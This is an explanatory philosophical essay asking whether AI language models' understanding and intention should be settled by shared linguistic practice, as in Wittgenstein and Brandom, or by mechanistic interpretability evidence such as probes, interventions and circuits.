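# What should settle whether AI systems understand and intend: shared practice or mechanistic evidence?

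## The question and what is needed to follow it

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems understand what they say and intend what they do. The dispute is mostly about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" on whether these models understand language. People also disagree about what would count as an answer.

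Suppose a student asks a language model why there are infinitely many prime numbers. The model gives Euclid's proof: if you multiply together all the primes in any finite list and add one, the result must have a prime factor that is missing from the list. The student objects that 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which isn't prime. The model answers that this is true, since 30,031 is 59 × 509, but that neither of those primes was on the list, which is all the proof needs. Ana and Tom are reading along. Ana says the model understands the proof. Tom says it has only produced the right words, because textbooks and web pages are full of Euclid's proof and this objection to it. They could question the model all afternoon without settling their disagreement, because Ana would take each good answer as more evidence of understanding, while Tom already expects good answers.

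In November 2026 Claude, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of primes. The proof is 17 million lines of code, and according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, independent mathematicians had run it through several proof-checking programs by the next day. The dispute is therefore no longer about whether AI systems perform well. Tom can accept all of this, because nothing in Tom's position required the machine to fail.

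### What a language model is

A language model is an artificial neural network, which is a very large calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a list of numbers and then revises that list, layer by layer, in the light of the other tokens. The numbers for "bat" may at first carry traces of both the animal and the sport, and lose the animal if "baseball" came earlier in the text. At the end the network gives every possible next token a probability:

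P(next token | all the tokens so far)

After "To be or not to", a language model gives the token "be" a high probability. To write a paragraph, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and calculates the probabilities again.

Language models get their abilities from training, not from hand-written rules about grammar or prime numbers. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) divide this training into two stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across a body of text, often trillions of words long, and an algorithm keeps adjusting the weights to reduce the prediction errors. The resulting system continues text plausibly but can't reliably follow an instruction. In posttraining, developers train it further on examples of good replies, and then on people's rankings of its own replies. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate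 steps before they answer.

The goal a system was trained on does not fully describe what the system does. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a language model only predicts tokens because developers trained it to predict tokens. That argument also overlooks posttraining. A better sceptical argument is that text contains words but not the things they refer to. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system that has only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, who goes from word to word and never reaches a thing. How much this proves depends on one's theory of meaning. Some philosophers hold that words keep their reference as they pass from one user to the next, in which case a model might inherit it from the people who wrote its training text. The argument is also weaker for words about abstract things,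 such as prime numbers, than for words about things people can see and touch, such as bananas.

### Performance and competence

A system's performance is what it does on a given occasion. Its competence is the underlying ability that would explain the performance and carry over to new cases. Performance is evidence of competence, but further facts can overturn that evidence. For example, the test questions may have appeared in the model's training data, or the model may rely on a superficial pattern that happens to correlate with the right answers.

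Failures can also mislead. In a standard psychological test, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the test-taker must say what that person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, could pass such tests, but when the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, it missed that the person could see the popcorn. That looks like performance without competence. But Keller and Eisenmann also report later work by Pi and colleagues, who found that many such errors went away once the text spelled out what a transparent bag lets a person see. In those cases, the model seems to have had more trouble with what transparency implies than with reasoning about beliefs.

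Better tests help with this only up to a point. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models can give the same answers to the same questions and compute them in entirely different ways. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine since nicknamed Blockhead that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Real language models differ from Blockhead because they write sentences that appear nowhere in their training text and have a limited capacity to memorise. Still, if a lookup table could in principle pass any conversational test, we should expect more conversation to leave Ana and Tom's question unresolved.

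### Looking inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a network between input and output. Researchers can record every number in the calculation, whereas no one can record a brain's activity that completely. The hard part is working out what role those numbers play.

At any one layer, the network's activity on a given token is a long list of numbers, h. A *feature* is a pattern in this activity that corresponds to some property of the input or output. Usually the pattern is a direction, meaning a fixed list of multipliers φ that makes the weighted sum φ · h large when the property is present and small when it is absent. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages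 and for pictures of it, and it reached its highest values only for that bridge.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a network's activity. One such property is whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. After "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are" because the subject is plural, even though the nearest noun is singular. Researchers record the network's activity on many sentences whose subjects they have already labelled, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. If the probe does well, the activity contains information about the subject's number, but the network may not use it.

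That requires an *intervention*, in which researchers change the internal state and watch the behaviour. When Lasri and colleagues erased the information about singular and plural, the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects, so it had been relying on that information. Anthropic's researchers instead amplified the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

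A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. In one well-known circuit, the induction head, two components together continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Ada Quill" appeared on the first page and the text has now reached "Ada" again, one component has already marked "Quill" as the token that came after "Ada". The other finds that mark and raises the probability of "Quill".

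These methods have limits. A circuit that researchers find may be only one of several that produce a behaviour, and Barez and colleagues note that most current methods explain the choice of a single token, which is far from explaining a whole argument. Millière and Buckner add a more philosophical difficulty. Even when a probe and an intervention show that a state carries information about plural subjects and that the network uses it, they cannot by themselves show that the state is *supposed* to track plural subjects, so that it would be mistaken if it occurred with a singular one. Showing that also requires a theory of what the state is for, which the measurements don't supply.

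### What "settle" can mean

An *attribution* credits a system with a mental property, such as understanding a word or intending an outcome. Someone who asks what settles an attribution could be asking what makes it true, how anyone finds out whether it is true, or who is entitled to decide what people will treat as true. A *constitutive* claim answers the first question, an *evidential* claim answers the second, and an *authority* claim answers the third. These claims are easy to confuse because the three questions have nearly the same answer for some attributions.

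"This coin is gold" is true if the coin consists of atoms with 79 protons. A jeweller finds out by weighing it or testing it with acid. A customs office may have the authority to tax the coin as gold, but its ruling can't turn brass into gold. For "this coin is legal tender", what makes the claim true, how people find out and who has the authority to decide are closely linked. The legislature makes the claim true by passing a law, and people find out by reading that law. A whole town can still be wrong about whether a coin is legal tender if it goes on accepting one that the law has withdrawn.

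The Riemann hypothesis is like the gold. Facts about a certain function make it true, and people found out that it was true by using proof checkers. The Clay Mathematics Institute decides who gets its million-dollar prize for a solution, but its decision won't change whether the hypothesis is true. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president as saying that the prize rules date from "a pre-AI era". The word "proof" is less straightforward. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians should want a proof they can grasp and share with one another, which 17 million lines of code do not give them. Running the checkers again won't settle that dispute, because it is about what a proof is.

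So is "the model understands Euclid's proof" more like "this coin is gold" or more like "this coin is legal tender"?

### Two answers

On the practice-based view, words like "understand" get their meaning from the shared activity of using words, teaching them, correcting one another and giving reasons. This idea owes much to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. To understand is to have a place in that activity, where other people can challenge what you say, you owe them an answer, and you lose standing if you have none. Having that place is a social status, like being married, rather than an inner state, so examining a machine by itself could never reveal it. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, defends a strict version in which the test is "not behavioral but positional" and no level of capability is enough to pass it. Fenoglio denies that today's models occupy such a position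 but leaves open whether future institutions could give them one. An appeal to ordinary practice can also lead to the opposite verdict. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start from the fact that people literally describe chatbots as answering questions, and conclude that we have good reason to credit them with the beliefs and intentions that answering involves.

Defenders of the mechanistic view think "understands" is more like "gold". They hold that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect. (Beckmann and Queloz, who argue this way, cite Wittgenstein's own phrase "seeing connections".) If a system has such a grasp, something inside it must bring scattered cases under one representation that then guides what the system does. Interpretability researchers can look for such structures and test them by intervention. If they find them, they have good reason to attribute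 understanding, and much less reason if they find only memorised fragments. Beckmann and Queloz think a single model contains both, so they would ask Ana and Tom which mechanism was at work when the model dealt with 30,031.

The practice-based view is mainly constitutive, meaning that it concerns what makes the attribution true. The mechanistic view, at least as researchers usually apply it, is mainly evidential, and to that extent both could be right. Doctors use blood tests to detect a disease without supposing that the word "disease" means a test result. But the mechanistic view also needs the constitutive premise that understanding consists in having the right internal organisation, and this conflicts with the practice-based view. A strict defender of either view has to say something uncomfortable about at least one of two cases: a Blockhead that everyone treats as a full partner in giving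 and asking for reasons, and a network with exactly the right circuits but no place in anyone's practice. Neither view is mainly about authority, although people easily move from "our practice gives the word its meaning" to "we may decide whether this machine understands", and that step needs its own argument.

The answer has practical consequences. A hospital that relies on a model's advice needs to know whether the model's good record comes from a method that will also work for an unusual patient or from a shortcut that won't. This is largely a question about mechanisms, however one defines "understand". Responsibility depends more on whether the system has standing in a shared practice. Fenoglio argues that responsibility cannot pass to a system that has no position in the practice of answering for what one says, so it stays with the people who build and use the system, however capable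 the system becomes. And if a model that writes "I would rather not" really intends or wants something, that may affect how people ought to treat it. In a survey of American adults that Millière and Buckner cite, 67% attributed at least some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. Consciousness is a different property from understanding, and most specialists doubt that current models have it, but the figure shows how readily people make such attributions while experts still disagree about what would make them true.

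## Wittgenstein on understanding as mastery of a shared practice

Wittgenstein supplied most of the arguments that defenders of the practice-based view still use in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He wrote very little in it about machines, and we can only guess what he would have thought of a language model. His examples are mostly shoppers, builders and schoolchildren. But he asked the same questions about the schoolchildren that Ana and Tom are asking about the model: what is our basis for saying that someone understands, and could something hidden prove us wrong?

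### Use, language-games and forms of life

Suppose you send someone to a shop with a slip that reads "five red apples". The shopkeeper opens the drawer marked "apples", looks up "red" on a colour chart, and counts to five, taking out an apple of that colour at each number. Wittgenstein says that the meaning of "five" was never in question here, only how the shopkeeper uses the word. This is the idea of *meaning as use*. In section 43, he writes that in a large class of cases, though not in all, the meaning of a word is its use in the language. Summaries tend to drop the restriction to a large class of cases.

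"Use" includes the activities that words are part of, not just which words appear together. A *language-game* is a piece of language together with the activities that go with it, such as buying fruit or telling a joke. In the simplest example, a builder calls "Slab!" and an assistant brings one. "Five slabs", said in the same tone of voice, can be an order if the assistant now has to fetch them, or a report if the assistant has just counted a pile.

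Language-games depend on a *form of life*, the shared reactions and ways of acting that people rely on without having decided on them. Nothing about a signpost itself determines that you should walk the way its finger points and not the opposite way. Signposts work because people, after a little training, simply do walk that way. Similarly, if people kept getting wildly different lengths for the same table, there would be no such thing as measuring it.

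In reply to an objector, Wittgenstein denies that human agreement decides what is true. People agree in the language they use, and what they say in it is true or false. A community's practice gives "two metres long" its meaning, but a table can still turn out to be shorter than everyone thought.

### Criteria and symptoms

A *criterion* for a word is part of what the word means, while a *symptom* is something that experience has shown to go along with it. A falling barometer is a symptom of rain, since people had to discover that the two go together. Drops of water falling from the sky are a criterion, because their connection with rain is part of what "rain" means and didn't have to be discovered. Drops from a neighbour's hose might still fool you into thinking it's raining, but Wittgenstein points out that they give the false appearance of rain in particular because of what "rain" means.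 So a criterion can mislead you on a particular occasion and still be a criterion.

What, then, are the criteria for understanding?

### The pupil who can go on

A teacher has a pupil copy the numbers from 0 to 9 and then continue alone. After some mistakes she continues correctly, and the teacher eventually says that she understands. Wittgenstein asks how far she has to get before the teacher may say so, and answers that no one can state a limit. An objector protests, as most of us would, that reaching the hundredth number is only an *application* of her understanding, and that the understanding itself is a state inside her that produces the right answers.

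To test this, he tells of someone who writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while a second person watches and suddenly says "Now I can go on!" What happened at that moment? Perhaps the second person had been trying out formulas and hit on

aₙ = n² + n − 1

which gives all five numbers and then 41. Perhaps he noticed that the differences were 4, 6, 8 and 10, so that the next had to be 12. Or he just thought "that's easy", or thought nothing in particular and wrote down 41. Wittgenstein argues that none of these events is the understanding, because the formula could come into the head of someone who had no idea what to do with it. And if we did find one process that took place in every case, why should *that* be the understanding? He thinks that what justifies the words "now I can go on" is the circumstances in which the formula comes to mind. We might count among them that the speaker has learned algebra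 and has used such formulas before. (Saul Kripke later drew from Wittgenstein's remarks on rules a sceptical puzzle about what makes it the case that someone follows one rule and not another.)

Understanding is also unlike a typical process. A pain can continue without a break from one day to the next and ease off at noon, but it would be strange to say that you have understood a word "continuously" since yesterday, or to ask whether your knowledge of how to play chess lasts all day or only during your moves. "Understands" is closer in meaning to "can" or "has mastered a technique", and a woman who can swim still has that ability when she gets out of the water.

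None of this rules out a brain state that explains the ability. In section 149 Wittgenstein calls such a state a disposition. He worries about calling it a state of *mind* because we would then need a second criterion for it, namely knowledge of how the apparatus is built, apart from what it does. Interpretability researchers can begin to apply that criterion to a network, which nobody could do with a pupil in 1953, and this is a good reason to revisit his argument.

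### When did the pupil begin to read?

In sections 156 to 158, Wittgenstein considers the wish to settle such questions by looking inside the person. "Reading" here means only saying written words aloud, whether or not the reader understands them. He imagines a teacher who trains people to do this and uses them as reading-machines. One pupil at first makes more or less random noises and occasionally gets a word roughly right. A bystander says the pupil is reading, but the teacher says it was an accident. When the pupil keeps getting words right, the teacher eventually says that now he can read.

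Wittgenstein says it makes no sense to ask which was the first word the pupil read, unless someone sets a rule for deciding, such as counting from the first of fifty words he reads correctly in a row. The pupil's behaviour changed, and that kind of change has no first word, much as a man who goes bald has no single hair whose loss made him bald.

The objector replies that we talk like this only because we know so little about the brain. If we knew more, we could see which connections the training had set up, look into the pupil's head and say, "Now he has read this word." Wittgenstein asks whether the objector knows this a priori, that is, without investigating, or whether it is only probable. He also asks how probable it is, and what the objector actually knows about the brain.

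We could also phrase Wittgenstein's question as whether the objector has discovered that reading consists in something inside the head or is insisting that it *must*. If it is a discovery, somebody must have made it by comparing the brains of pupils who read with the brains of pupils who got the words right by luck. That person would first have had to sort the pupils into those two groups the way the teacher does. Nobody had carried out such a study when Wittgenstein was writing. If the objector is sure without any study, then the objector has decided this in advance and will go on looking until something fits. Wittgenstein calls such a claim "a form of account which is very convincing to us".

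Wittgenstein accepts that we could use facts about a mechanism to settle when an artefact began to read, a concession that readers who use this passage against interpretability tend to overlook. If the reading-machine were an actual machine, turning marks into sounds as a player piano turns a paper roll into music, he thinks we might well say that it read only after someone had wired certain parts together. Only for the "living reading-machine" does he insist that "reading" meant reacting to written signs in certain ways, whatever the mechanism. A language model is an artefact whose wiring we can inspect, but we also talk to it much as we talk to one another, and Wittgenstein did not say how to treat a case that combines the two.

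In 1947, some years after writing the reading passage, Wittgenstein went further. In remarks that editors later published as sections 608 to 610 of *Zettel*, a collection of his cuttings, he calls it entirely natural to suppose that *no* process in the brain corresponds to thinking, so that nobody could ever read thoughts off a brain (quoted in Klagge, *Wittgenstein on Non-Mediative Causality*). He compares this to a plant whose seeds always grow into the same kind of plant, although nothing in the seed corresponds to it. You could tell what would grow only from the seed's history. He also asks why, if he recognises a man he met years ago, his nervous system must have kept a trace of the man. He adds that if this upsets our concept of causality, it is high time someone upset it.

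Taken as biology, the supposition is false of seeds, because a laboratory can tell from a seed's DNA what will grow. It is also false of language models. Researchers can record the calculation behind every output, and when Lasri and colleagues erased a model's information about singular and plural, its grammar got worse. Scholars disagree about whether Wittgenstein meant the supposition as biology. According to *A Gestalt-Model of Zettel 608* (2016), most take him to suggest that thought might arise from chaos at the centre of the nervous system, which is hard to reconcile with his view that philosophers should not advance theories. The paper's alternative is that the "chaos" is the bustle of human activities, from which thought emerges somewhat as a picture emerges from scattered patches. The reading example doesn't depend on which interpretation is right, because it needs only the fact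 that people can tell whether someone is reading without knowing anything about the brain.

### The private diary

Wittgenstein's *private language argument*, in sections 243 to 271, is aimed at ideas like the view that understanding is an inner matter because what counts is how it feels to the person who has it. Someone could hold this view and still accept all this about brains. In the argument, a man keeps a diary about a certain sensation and writes "S" on each day that he has it. The sensation has no outward signs, so he can't explain to anyone else what "S" means. He can only concentrate on the sensation and resolve to use "S" for the same thing in future. If he writes "S" again next week, he can check the entry against his memory of the first sensation, but he has nothing to check the memory against. It is as if he bought a second copy of the morning paper to make sure that the first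 one was true. Whatever seems right to him will be right, and Wittgenstein concludes that we therefore can't talk about "right" here.

The argument assumes that a word has a meaning only if there is a difference between using it correctly and only seeming to, and that this difference requires an independent check. The second assumption is weaker. The philosopher A. J. Ayer objected that every check ends with someone simply recognising something, even when we ask other people, so it is unclear why the diarist's unaided recognition should not count.

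Even if the argument works, it doesn't count against mechanistic evidence. It concerns what only one person could know about, whereas anyone with access to a model can record its network's activity. Wittgenstein imagines the diarist discovering that his blood pressure rises whenever he writes "S". The sign then has a use, because he can report the rise without an instrument. So the argument counts against Tom if his complaint is that the model lacks a private experience of understanding, but not if his complaint is that it looked up the answer.

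### The argument, premise by premise

Wittgenstein would probably have disliked seeing his remarks turned into a list, but the case against letting inner processes decide comes to roughly this:

1. People teach, correct and justify the word "understands" by public criteria, that is, by what someone says and does in suitable circumstances.
2. Inner processes are not among these criteria. At most they are symptoms.
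3. A symptom can't decide by itself whether a word applies, because it is evidence only so far as it goes along with the criteria.
4. Therefore inner processes can't by themselves decide whether someone understands.

The first premise is true of how we learn such words. As Wittgenstein notes, nobody learned what "saying the alphabet to yourself" means from a teacher who pointed to a process in the larynx or the brain. But the way we learn a word doesn't always determine what it applies to. Children learn "gold" from rings and coins, but a ring is gold because of its atoms. A defender of the argument can use the two ways of continuing 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 to show that "understands" is different. One person used a formula and another used the differences, and nobody would say that either failed to understand the series because of the method they used.

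Classroom judgements of understanding also depend less on outward behaviour than the premise suggests. A teacher who learns that a pupil memorised the answer sheet will stop saying that the pupil understands. This is an ordinary use of the word, since we have always cared how people arrive at their answers. Wittgenstein can treat the memorising as part of the circumstances. A few new questions would reveal it in a pupil, but no number of questions would reveal that Blockhead, an imaginary machine, looks up every reply in a table.

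The second premise faces stronger objections, some of them from Wittgenstein himself. In section 79 he remarks that scientific definitions fluctuate, so that what scientists observe alongside a phenomenon today they will use to define it tomorrow. He gives a medical example in *The Blue Book*, notes he dictated to students in the 1930s. If doctors define angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus, then finding the bacillus is the criterion for angina, and the sore throat by which people used to recognise it is a symptom. Scientists might similarly come to treat some pattern inside a network as a criterion for understanding.

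A Wittgensteinian can reply that this would give the old word a new meaning, which people would have to decide to adopt. Hilary Putnam, who argued against this view of science, would have said that doctors who found the virus behind polio were learning more about the same disease they had been talking about all along. That seems right for polio, which has one cause. Whether it is right for understanding depends on whether understanding has something like a single underlying mechanism. That seems unlikely if, as Barez and colleagues point out, two models can reach the same answers by entirely different computations. It would be easier to agree on a mechanism that rules out understanding. We can be confident that fetching a stored reply doesn't amount to understanding a proof, even if we don't know everything that understanding one involves.

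The history of the thermometer is relevant to the third premise. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot and cold. Later they trusted the readings over their sense of touch, for example when a metal doorknob felt colder than the wooden door around it but wasn't. Probes could likewise come to correct the judgments they were first checked against. To train a probe for singular and plural, researchers need sentences that people have already labelled, so the practice has to come first. But researchers don't have to side with the practice every time the two later disagree.

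A modest version of the conclusion therefore survives, which is that nobody could find understanding in a network without some prior idea, drawn from ordinary practice, of what to look for. What they find may still be relevant, and ordinary practice may not settle the question. Wittgenstein imagines a chair that disappears when you go to fetch it, comes back so that you can touch it, and then disappears again. We have no rules for whether to call that a chair, and we have never missed them. Our criteria for "understands" developed among creatures that gave good answers and also had a body, a childhood and something to lose. A system that can prove theorems without any of these may be another case for which we have no rules.

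### Can a part understand?

Another objection is that the mechanistic view puts understanding in the wrong kind of place. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle described a visitor who tours the colleges, libraries and laboratories of Oxford and then asks where the university is. Ryle called this a *category mistake*, because the university is the way the buildings and the people in them are organised, not another building. Someone who has seen everything a pupil can do with a proof and then asks where the understanding is may be making the same mistake.

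Ryle's argument works against anyone who treats understanding as something extra behind the performance. It works less well against Beckmann and Queloz, who are looking for the organisation that makes the performance possible, because Ryle told the visitor to look for organisation. Fenoglio uses "category mistake" for a different error, in which people project properties such as agency onto the machine when those properties exist only within human communicative practice. But this is an error only if the properties do exist only there, which is disputed.

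In 2003, the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker similarly criticized neuroscientists for writing that the brain believes, interprets and decides, when only the whole animal does these things. They called this the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the theory of parts and wholes. They drew the idea from Wittgenstein, who observes that when someone's hand hurts, we comfort the sufferer, not the hand, and look into his face. In section 281 he writes that we can say only of a living human being, and of what resembles or behaves like one, that it has sensations, sees, or is conscious.

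The charge is fair against a researcher who writes that a circuit "knows" the subject is plural. But the researcher can say instead that the model gets the verb right because of the circuit, just as an aeroplane flies because of its engines, which don't fly by themselves. This correction doesn't change the evidence. The charge does show that we aren't sure what the whole is with an AI system, as we are with a dog. It might be the trained network, the chatbot together with its memory and tools, or an arrangement that includes the people who use it.

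Scientists also stretch words, often without causing confusion. "Computer" used to be a job title for people who did calculations. Engineers who gave the name to machines committed no fallacy, because the word acquired new criteria. The danger is in drawing conclusions that only the old criteria support, such as that the machines must find arithmetic tedious. If researchers give "understands" a technical sense, they need to watch for the same mistake.

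### Wittgenstein's followers on language models

Wittgenstein asks in section 359 whether a machine could think. He answers in section 360 that we say something thinks only if it is a human being or like one. He adds that this isn't an empirical statement, and that we also say dolls think. Whether a machine could think then depends largely on what counts as "like" a human being, and philosophers who learned from him have reached opposite conclusions about that.

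Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, thinks that language models do not understand. Durt distinguishes *co-text*, the words around a word, from *context*, which also includes the situation, the speakers' purposes and the life they share. Models work only with co-text. The computer scientist Christopher Manning had argued that if someone tells you a shehnai is like a traditional Indian oboe, you learn part of what "shehnai" means, and that models learn meanings from such connections too. Durt replies that the explanation teaches you something only because you already understand some of its words. A small child can learn "cat" from one example because the furry animal, and people showing each other things, already mean something to the child.

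Durt adds that a camera and motors wouldn't help, because the model would only receive more data. But the same reasoning would rule out human understanding, since a brain receives only nerve signals. The argument is stronger when it appeals to the child's life, in which cats and other people matter, than when it appeals to the form in which information arrives. Durt still thinks models do more than parrot, because the patterns in co-text come from human language use and are so bound up with its context that they can make up for much of what the model lacks. Emanuele Bottazzi Grifoni and Roberta Ferrario are harsher, as Fenoglio reports. They hold that fluent models bewitch us, because they offer statistical regularity where real communication needs the "dynamic constancy" of human practice.

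Mollema (2024) takes a position in between in *Social AI and The Equation of Wittgenstein's Language User*, accepting that language models are language users in Wittgenstein's sense but rejecting the further step of ascribing psychological properties to them. Mollema traces this mistake to functionalism, described as the idea that an AI system has a psychological property if its states mirror the brain states that give rise to that property in us. On Mollema's view, the models lack life, because they don't maintain themselves and can't die. Mollema thinks we might be right to ascribe psychological properties to an artificial system that maintained itself, could die, and behaved like a human language user.

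That is plausible for pain, but it is harder to see why it should hold for understanding, which Wittgenstein ties closely to the mastery of a technique. Section 281 is about sensation, sight, hearing and consciousness, and doesn't mention understanding. If a model really has mastered the use of a word, it is unclear what more it needs to understand the word.

More permissive readers start from this gap. Reto Gubelmann has argued that models come close to understanding language because they systematically register how people use words. Others borrow Wittgenstein's story of the beetle. Everyone has a box whose contents they call a "beetle", and nobody can look into anyone else's box. The word can have a use among these people even if the boxes contain different things, or nothing, so its use can't depend on the contents. These readers argue that it is likewise pointless to ask for a hidden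 something behind a model's competent use of words.

The story removes one bad reason for denying that models understand, but it doesn't show that producing the right words is enough. In one of Wittgenstein's examples, my right hand puts money into my left hand, and my left hand writes a receipt, but this isn't a gift, because none of the usual consequences follow. A chatbot's apology may be similar. The words are correct, but nothing follows for the chatbot, which has no friendship to repair and no reputation of the kind a person has. An explanation of Euclid's proof is different, since most of what should follow is more mathematics, which the model can supply. A reader who takes language-games seriously might therefore give different verdicts for different games, and be suspicious of a single verdict for all of them.

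Other Wittgensteinians use him more to change the question than to answer it. According to Fenoglio's summary, Fintan Mallory draws on Wittgenstein's refusal to explain fluent speech by an inner act of understanding to make sense of how a model can be fluent without understanding as humans do, while Murray Shanahan traces talk of a model's beliefs to our habits of speech. Marie Theresa O'Connor asks whether AI systems are fellow participants in the language-game and concludes that behaviour alone can't decide it. This fits with Wittgenstein, who always asked about the circumstances as well as the behaviour, although people often accuse his tradition of caring only about behaviour.

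Beran's *Alone Together* examines one such circumstance, trust. The example is a conversation between two people about an elusive experience of listening to music, which is almost private in the diarist's sense. Neither can be sure of having understood the other, and they overcome this uncertainty through trust and effort. Beran finds that a conversation with ChatGPT lacks this trust and any productive friction, so the uncertainty remains. Beran offers this as a remark about our present concepts and makes no claim about whether chatbots have minds or what they will be able to do.

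Wittgenstein used the phrase "form of life" only a handful of times and never said what having one requires. Durt takes it to require a shared and already meaningful world, Mollema takes it to require mortality, and Beran's remarks suggest that it requires trust. An AI system could meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. A household robot that a family had relied on and confided in for twenty years might come to have the trust that Beran finds missing, but it would still fail Mollema's test if it had no life of its own to sustain.

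## Brandom on understanding as holding and tracking commitments

The American philosopher Robert Brandom spells out what someone has to do to take part in a shared practice of using words, which Wittgenstein never did. In the lectures *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (2018), he describes speakers as people who make claims, answer for them, and keep track of what others have claimed. Philosophers call his view *inferentialism* because it explains what a sentence means by what people may infer from it and what they may infer it from. Some have used it to argue that language models understand nothing, while others think it describes language models rather well.

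### The space of reasons

Brandom builds on Wilfrid Sellars, who introduced the phrase "space of reasons" in a 1956 essay. Suppose a thermometer in a pond reads 18 degrees, and Ana puts a hand in the water and says it's about 18 degrees. Both have responded to the temperature, and the thermometer is probably more accurate. But Sellars thought that when we say Ana *knows* the temperature, we do more than describe her state. We place what she said among the things that people can justify, question and use to justify something else. Ana can tell us why she thinks so, and she can conclude that the pond isn't about to freeze.

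Sellars thought of concepts the same way. As Brandom puts it, a response has conceptual content if it plays a role in making claims and in giving and asking for reasons. Someone who grasps the concept *cold* can tell in practice what follows from calling something cold and what would show that it is cold.

This is a claim about what understanding consists in. Brandom asks what counts as thinking, and leaves it to psychologists and AI researchers to find out how anyone does it. A complete description of a model's circuits would answer only the second question. He doesn't rule machines out by definition, though. He distinguishes *sentience*, the awareness we share with other animals, from *sapience*, the understanding of concepts. He thinks computers aren't sentient, because they aren't alive, but that his approach might clarify whether they could be sapient.

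### Keeping score

For Brandom, when you assert something, you take responsibility for it, which he calls undertaking a *commitment*. You may or may not have an *entitlement* to it, meaning the right to go on claiming it, and anyone can ask whether you do. The people you talk to keep track of your commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls *scorekeeping*. MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, describes the simplest score as a list of the claims a speaker is committed to, with a star beside each one the speaker is also entitled to.

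The scorekeeper uses three relations between claims to update the list. First, commitment to one claim can commit you to another. If you say that boysenberries are red, you are also committed to their being coloured. Second, entitlement to one claim can entitle you to another, although further facts can cancel that entitlement. If you are entitled to say that the berries are red, you may be entitled to say that they are edible. Third, some claims are incompatible. If you are committed to saying both that the berries are red and that they are blue, you are entitled to neither claim.

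Now suppose Ben tells Ana that 91 is prime. Here is Ana's score for Ben as the conversation goes on.

| What happens | Ben's commitments, on Ana's score (★ = entitled) |
|---|---|
| Ben says that 91 is prime. | 91 is prime ★; 7 does not divide 91 ★ |
| Ana asks how he knows. | 91 is prime; 7 does not divide 91 |
| Ben says that his textbook lists 91 as a prime. | The textbook lists 91 ★; 91 is prime ★; 7 does not divide 91 ★ |
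| Ana points out that 7 × 13 = 91. Ben does the sum and agrees. | The textbook lists 91 ★; 91 is prime; 7 does not divide 91; 7 × 13 = 91 |
| Ben takes back the claim that 91 is prime. | The textbook lists 91 ★; 7 × 13 = 91 ★ |

Ben gets his first stars because speakers are entitled by default to what they say. Ana's challenge removes that entitlement, and Ben regains it by citing something that supports the claim. When he accepts the sum, he is committed to claims that can't all be true, and the conflicting claims lose their stars. When he takes back "91 is prime", its consequence about 7 also comes off the list, and the sum gets a star because nothing left on the list conflicts with it.

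Ben was committed to 7 not dividing 91 from the start, even if he had never thought about 7. So a commitment in this sense isn't a thought, and you wouldn't find it by examining Ben. According to Brandom, understanding what someone says is knowing what it commits them to, what would entitle them to it, and what is incompatible with it. Ana shows that she knows these things by keeping the score as she does, and she needs no special inner act to understand Ben. There is no official score. If Tom had been listening and distrusted the textbook, he would have left the stars off in the third row.

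MacFarlane points out that the score shows which commitments Ben has and whether he is entitled to them, but not how he came by them. If Ben had guessed that 91 was prime and only afterwards found it in the textbook, his third row would look the same. MacFarlane concludes that Brandom has given us rules for keeping score, not rules for inferring one thing from another. Similarly, Blockhead, with its table of stored replies, could earn the same stars as a mathematician. Brandom's defenders could say that a scorekeeper who found out about the table would stop awarding the stars. That seems right, but then a fact about the mechanism has affected the score.

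To explain why pragmatists don't treat such facts as decisive, MacFarlane compares their attitude to meaning with our attitude to the word "chic". It would be absurd to say that a coat meets every public standard for being chic but isn't really chic, because we have no use for the word beyond those standards. Pragmatists think talk of meaning is similar, whereas their opponents allow for facts about meaning that you could discover only by cutting open a speaker's brain. "Understands" seems less like "chic" than the pragmatist's argument requires, because we often use it to predict how someone will cope with a new case, and that depends partly on what is going on inside them.

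### What the parrot lacks

Brandom often introduces his view by asking what distinguishes a parrot that squawks "that's red" whenever it sees something red from a person who says the same thing on the same occasions. Wanderer quotes the question in *Parrots*. Both the parrot and the person respond reliably to red things, and so could a light sensor. But the parrot, as Brandom says, doesn't treat "That's red" as incompatible with "That's green", as following from "That's scarlet", or as implying "That's coloured", so it lacks the concept of red. In scorekeeping terms, the parrot's list of commitments would never get beyond one entry, and the parrot couldn't keep a list for anyone else.

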